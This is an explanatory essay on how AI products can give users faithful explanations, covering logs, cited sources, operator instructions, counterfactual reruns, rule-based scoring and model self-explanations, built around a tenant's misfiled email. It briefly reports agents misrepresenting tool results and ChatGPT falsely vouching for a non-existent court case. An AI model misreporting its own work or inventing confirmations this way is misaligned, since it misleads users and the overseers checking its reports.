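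Interventions can rule out a bad description of how a model works, but more than one description can pass the test. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and described them as representing numbers as points on a helix and combining them by a process like turning the hands of a clock. Their experiments also indicated that this structure affects the answers. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as largely compatible, although some important features in their own account don't fit the helix.

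That hardly matters for arithmetic, but it could for the tenant. One researcher might label a group of features "automated message" and another "circular", and suppressing the group would lead the system to mark the landlord's message as important under either label. But the first label suggests changing the sender's address, and the second suggests changing the greeting. Only a counterfactual test on the message itself would show which label is right, and that test requires no access to the activations.

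## What can a product offer a user who asks why?

A company that rents its language model usually can't see the model's activations, but it controls the software around the model. That software can record what the assistant did, keep the documents it retrieved, and rerun the assistant on an altered message. The company can therefore make some true statements about an output without knowing how the model computed it.

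The table ranks six kinds of statement by how well a product can back them up, with the best first:

| Kind of statement | Example for the tenant | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | "The assistant filed this message on Monday at 9.14" | A log that the software wrote at the time |
| Source the user can open | "Your notice period is two months", with a link to the lease | The document |
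| Operator's instruction | "The company tells the assistant to give automated notices low priority" | The stored text of the instruction |
| Rerun with one change | "From another address, this message would usually have reached your inbox" | Repeated tests |
| Rule outside the model | "The message scored −1 and needed 1" | The rule, and the values the model filled in |
| Model's own account | "It read like a circular" | None until someone tests it |

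### Records of what the assistant did

A log can show that the agent moved the dental appointment, when it did so, and which messages it had retrieved first. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, because a model's report of its own work may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can misrepresent what a tool returned, and recommend checking the agents' summaries against the raw logs.

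Logs are easy to make but slow to read, since agents produce material faster than people can follow it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. The tenant would see the moved appointment and the confirmed plumber on one screen. Logs also contain private messages, so the longer a company keeps them, the greater the privacy risk.

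A reader can easily mistake the order of events in a log for an explanation. If the agent opened the landlord's message and then the calendar, the message probably prompted it to open the calendar, but the log records only the order of the two steps.

### Sources the user can open

Sarkar counts links to web sources as "true explanations" because they rely on authorities separate from the model. They are safer to trust than the model's own claims. He describes how New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The case did not exist, and the lawyers could have found that out by searching either database.

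But a link doesn't show what produced a sentence. The model might have written "two months" without using the lease, because many leases have that notice period. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes the links as content related to parts of Gemini's response. An older help page, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, covered a feature that runs a web search to check a finished reply. It said more explicitly that a link from this feature was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

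A product could separate the two cases by labeling some links "retrieved before the answer" and others "found afterwards". Only documents in the first group could have influenced the answer as retrieved sources. Both kinds of link help readers who open them, but Kim and colleagues found that many people don't. The mere presence of links can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### The operator's instructions

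If the operator allows it, the product can show the tenant the hidden instruction about automated notices. The software should copy the instruction from storage, since a model asked to quote it may paraphrase it or make it up. A tenant who reads the instruction will naturally assume that it affected the label, but the copied text proves only that the model received it.

If an operator shows its instructions, competitors can copy them and senders of junk mail can write messages that evade them. An operator that keeps the wording secret can still remove the relevant line, rerun the assistant and tell the tenant whether the label changed, which is more useful to the tenant than the wording alone.

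### Reruns with one change

Of the options on this list, only rerunning the language model on edited versions of the message gives direct evidence of which parts of the input affected its decision. The product has to run each version many times. Running five versions 20 times each takes 100 runs, about as much computation as sorting a day's mail for someone who receives 100 messages. A company could afford this for a user who requests an explanation once a week, but not for every label.

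The company also has to store the full context of the original decision and keep the same model version available. For an agent, it needs copies of the calendar and mailbox too, so that the test does not move the dental appointment again.

Accurate results can mislead if the company leaves some out, just as a lender can mislead by choosing which change to report. To prevent this, the product could always test the same list of inputs and report every result.

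### A rule outside the model

A developer can also take the decision away from the language model. The model reads the message and fills in a few fields, and a fixed rule turns those fields into a decision.

The clinic score that Pafla and colleagues describe is a rule of this kind. It sends patients with at least 2 points to a heart specialist the same day. When the doctor asks why a patient with 2.5 points qualified, the nurse answers that the tracing was abnormal and the troponin was raised. She is right to leave out the patient's age, because the patient would still have had 2 points without the half point for age. The other two findings were worth 1 point each, so removing either one would have lowered the score to 1.5, below the threshold.

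Before the troponin result is known, when the score would have been only 1.5, the chat assistant in the same example recommends seeing the patient, citing the patient's age and the tracing. When asked what would reverse its advice, it mentions a normal troponin result together with a less worrying tracing. After the result comes in, both its advice and its reasons change, and the staff have no fixed set of factors to check them against. The score is easier to check, but it could still send the wrong people home, and Pafla and colleagues don't say which recommendation was right for this patient.

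An email assistant could use a similar rule, with invented points:

| Field | Points | Correct value for the landlord's message |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the reader to do something by a date | +2 | Yes |
| Concerns the reader's home, job or bank | +1 | Yes |
| Comes from an automated address | −1 | Yes |
| Has the same text for many people | −1 | Yes |

A message needs 1 point to reach the inbox, and the landlord's message has exactly 1. If the model misses the date, the score falls to −1 and the software hides the message. The product can then show the tenant the four fields. The tenant will see "Asks the reader to do something by a date: no", recognise the mistake and correct it, and the message will move to the inbox.

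The rule's arithmetic is as certain as MYCIN's, but the model can supply it with wrong values. The tenant can check each value against the message but won't know why the model missed the date. A model that is already likely to hide a message might also fill in the fields with values that lead to that result. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for each field in a separate run and keeping the rule out of the model's context.

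The main drawback is that four fields can't cover everything that makes a message important. If a friend writes only "please ring me", the message scores 0 and the rule hides it. A language model might have detected that the friend was in trouble.

Pafla and colleagues also warn that putting a chatbot on top of an explainable model can obscure the model. The product should therefore show the fields and the total directly instead of having the language model describe them.

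### Repairing a system and knowing why it acted

Pafla and colleagues call a system explainable only to the extent that people can probe, predict and repair it. By that standard, a fluent reason or a diagram of the model's features is an explanation only if people can use it to do those things.

They illustrate this with a waiting room where patients take numbered tickets. The screen calls 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" and lists reasons such as stronger symptoms, but the patients keep arguing and the queue breaks down. A senior clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket 10 will follow. She points to a banner that will show any future exception. People sit down again, although nobody has explained how the assistant ranked the patients.

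Someone who asks why a system did something usually wants to know about the past, but under this account an explanation helps them predict and repair what the system will do next. The tenant could add a preference that fixes the problem and still not know what happened on Monday. After a phone company refused CK a contract, she needed to know how it had assessed her so that she could challenge the decision.

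A false reason would pass a test based only on whether people can carry on. In the waiting room, the clerk's announcement would have restored order just as well if there had been no bus accident, but she would have deceived the patients. They could check her promise that ticket 10 would come next, but not her reason for the delay.

Pafla and colleagues consider a different objection, that the assistant lacked information and could have made the clerk's announcement if it had known about the accident. They accept that more information could help, but only if it lets the system take part in the situation as the clerk does. This reply doesn't settle whether the announcement has to be true.

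Their standard is still good for deciding what to build, as long as designers also require explanations to be faithful. The clinic score meets both requirements, because the nurse can predict the next decision using the same sum that produced this one.

### The model's own account

Sarkar considers it a dark pattern (a design that misleads users) to present a model's self-explanation as a real explanation. He proposes that a model asked to explain itself should reply that it is "incapable of explaining" its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, with a reminder that these do not explain why it gave that answer.

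For the landlord's message, the arguments for the label would be the automated address and the impersonal greeting, and the argument against it would be that someone needs access to the flat on Thursday. The tenant could see from these that the label was wrong, but wouldn't learn what caused the system to apply it.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Sarkar cites research in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension and people reasoned better when an AI framed its explanations as questions, but neither finding tests the disclaimer. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing people arguments for a second answer as well as the AI's first choice did not measurably improve their decisions, though they saw no disclaimer.

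The word "incapable" is also too strong. Sarkar himself mentions a study in which models' reports of which words had influenced them performed about as well as LIME, a standard method that varies the input and measures the effect. Mayne, Plunkett and their colleagues also found some self-explanations informative in their experiments. It would therefore be false for a product to state that its self-explanations are never informative.

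These results are averages, but the tenant is asking about one message. A better label would be "This is the model's guess at its reasons. Nobody has tested it." The product could put a "Test this" button next to the guess to start a rerun. The self-explanation would be a quick way to choose what to test, since the software can't try every possible change. Users might still ignore the label, read the fluent explanation and never press the button.

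Sarkar's disclaimer makes the most sense in a product that has nothing better to offer. He expects the disclaimer to be replaced over time by tools such as citations and separate programs that describe a model's output.

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Outlook show

The makers' own documentation describes parts of this list, mostly records and sources.

ChatGPT can show a Sources list below a reply that draws on personal information. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list can include past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files and connected emails. The user can open some of these, correct a saved memory or mark a source as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The article doesn't list operators' instructions as a source.

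A ChatGPT user can also roughly test whether personalisation affected an answer by asking the same question in a temporary chat with personalisation switched off. The user must choose this before the chat begins, and OpenAI may still use limited personal context in rare, high-risk situations.

**Gemini** can draw on a user's other Google apps. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used, and advises users to ask if it doesn't. A reference the user can open is a source, but Gemini's answer when asked may be only its own account of what it used.

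Gemini also has a "Try without personalization" option, which Google says regenerates a personalised reply. In Google's announcement, Gemini suggests an overnight train journey. If the new reply leaves out the train, personal information may have prompted the suggestion. The option removes all personal information at once, so it can't show which item mattered, and a single new reply may differ by chance.

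**Copilot in Outlook** is the closest of the three to the tenant's assistant, but it would help the tenant least. Microsoft says Copilot gives a few lines explaining why it treats a message as important, and *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* also mentions a reason why an email might matter. Neither source mentions a reason for ranking a message low. The low-priority marker is also off by default, so a user may not know that Copilot has ranked a message low.

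Copilot leaves some messages unranked, including encrypted mail it can't read, mail with very little content and mail the sender has marked as unimportant. If a message has no marker, Copilot may have rated it as ordinary or never assessed it. A simple record would show the user which. Changes to a user's criteria also apply only to future mail, so the user can't test the label on an old message by adding a new criterion.

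### An answer for the tenant

A company that kept the right records and could run the tests could give the tenant this answer, one row at a time. The first two rerun results come from the earlier invented test of the landlord's message, and the other two are newly invented. The last column gives the Guideline 11 pattern each part uses.

| What the product tells the tenant | Evidence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
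| "The assistant filed this message as unimportant on Monday at 9.14. It asked for access to your flat on Thursday, so it should have gone to your inbox." | Log and message | 11A, local explanation |
| "The label depended on the no-reply address. With your landlord's personal address, it changed in 18 of 20 tests. With a friendlier greeting and wording, it changed in 1 of 20, the same as with no change." | Reruns | 11D, inputs mapped to outputs |
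| "It also depended on an instruction from our company, which we keep confidential. Without it, the label changed in 17 of 20 tests." | Reruns | 11D |
| "The assistant also filed two other messages from this address as unimportant. Open them here." | Log | 11F, examples |
| "If you add the preference 'Messages about access to my flat are important', this message reaches your inbox in 20 of 20 tests. Add it?" | Reruns | 11G, "What if?" |

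The answer includes both the address and the instruction because removing either one usually changed the label. It doesn't explain how the model interpreted the address. It applies Pattern 11F loosely, since the two other messages share an address with this one but the model may not have treated them as similar. They are still worth showing because the tenant may have missed something else.

The answer leaves out Pattern 11B, a global explanation, because the tenant asked about one message. It refers only to "this message" because Microsoft warns designers not to imply that a local explanation applies to other decisions. Microsoft also lists too much information as a pitfall, so the product could show the first row and the offer of a new preference immediately and put the test results behind a link.

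The software can insert the log entries and test results into fixed sentences. If the language model wrote the explanation instead, it might add a fluent but untested reason. If the company has replaced the model since Monday and kept no copy, the software should show the tenant only the log entries and a notice that the old decision can no longer be tested.
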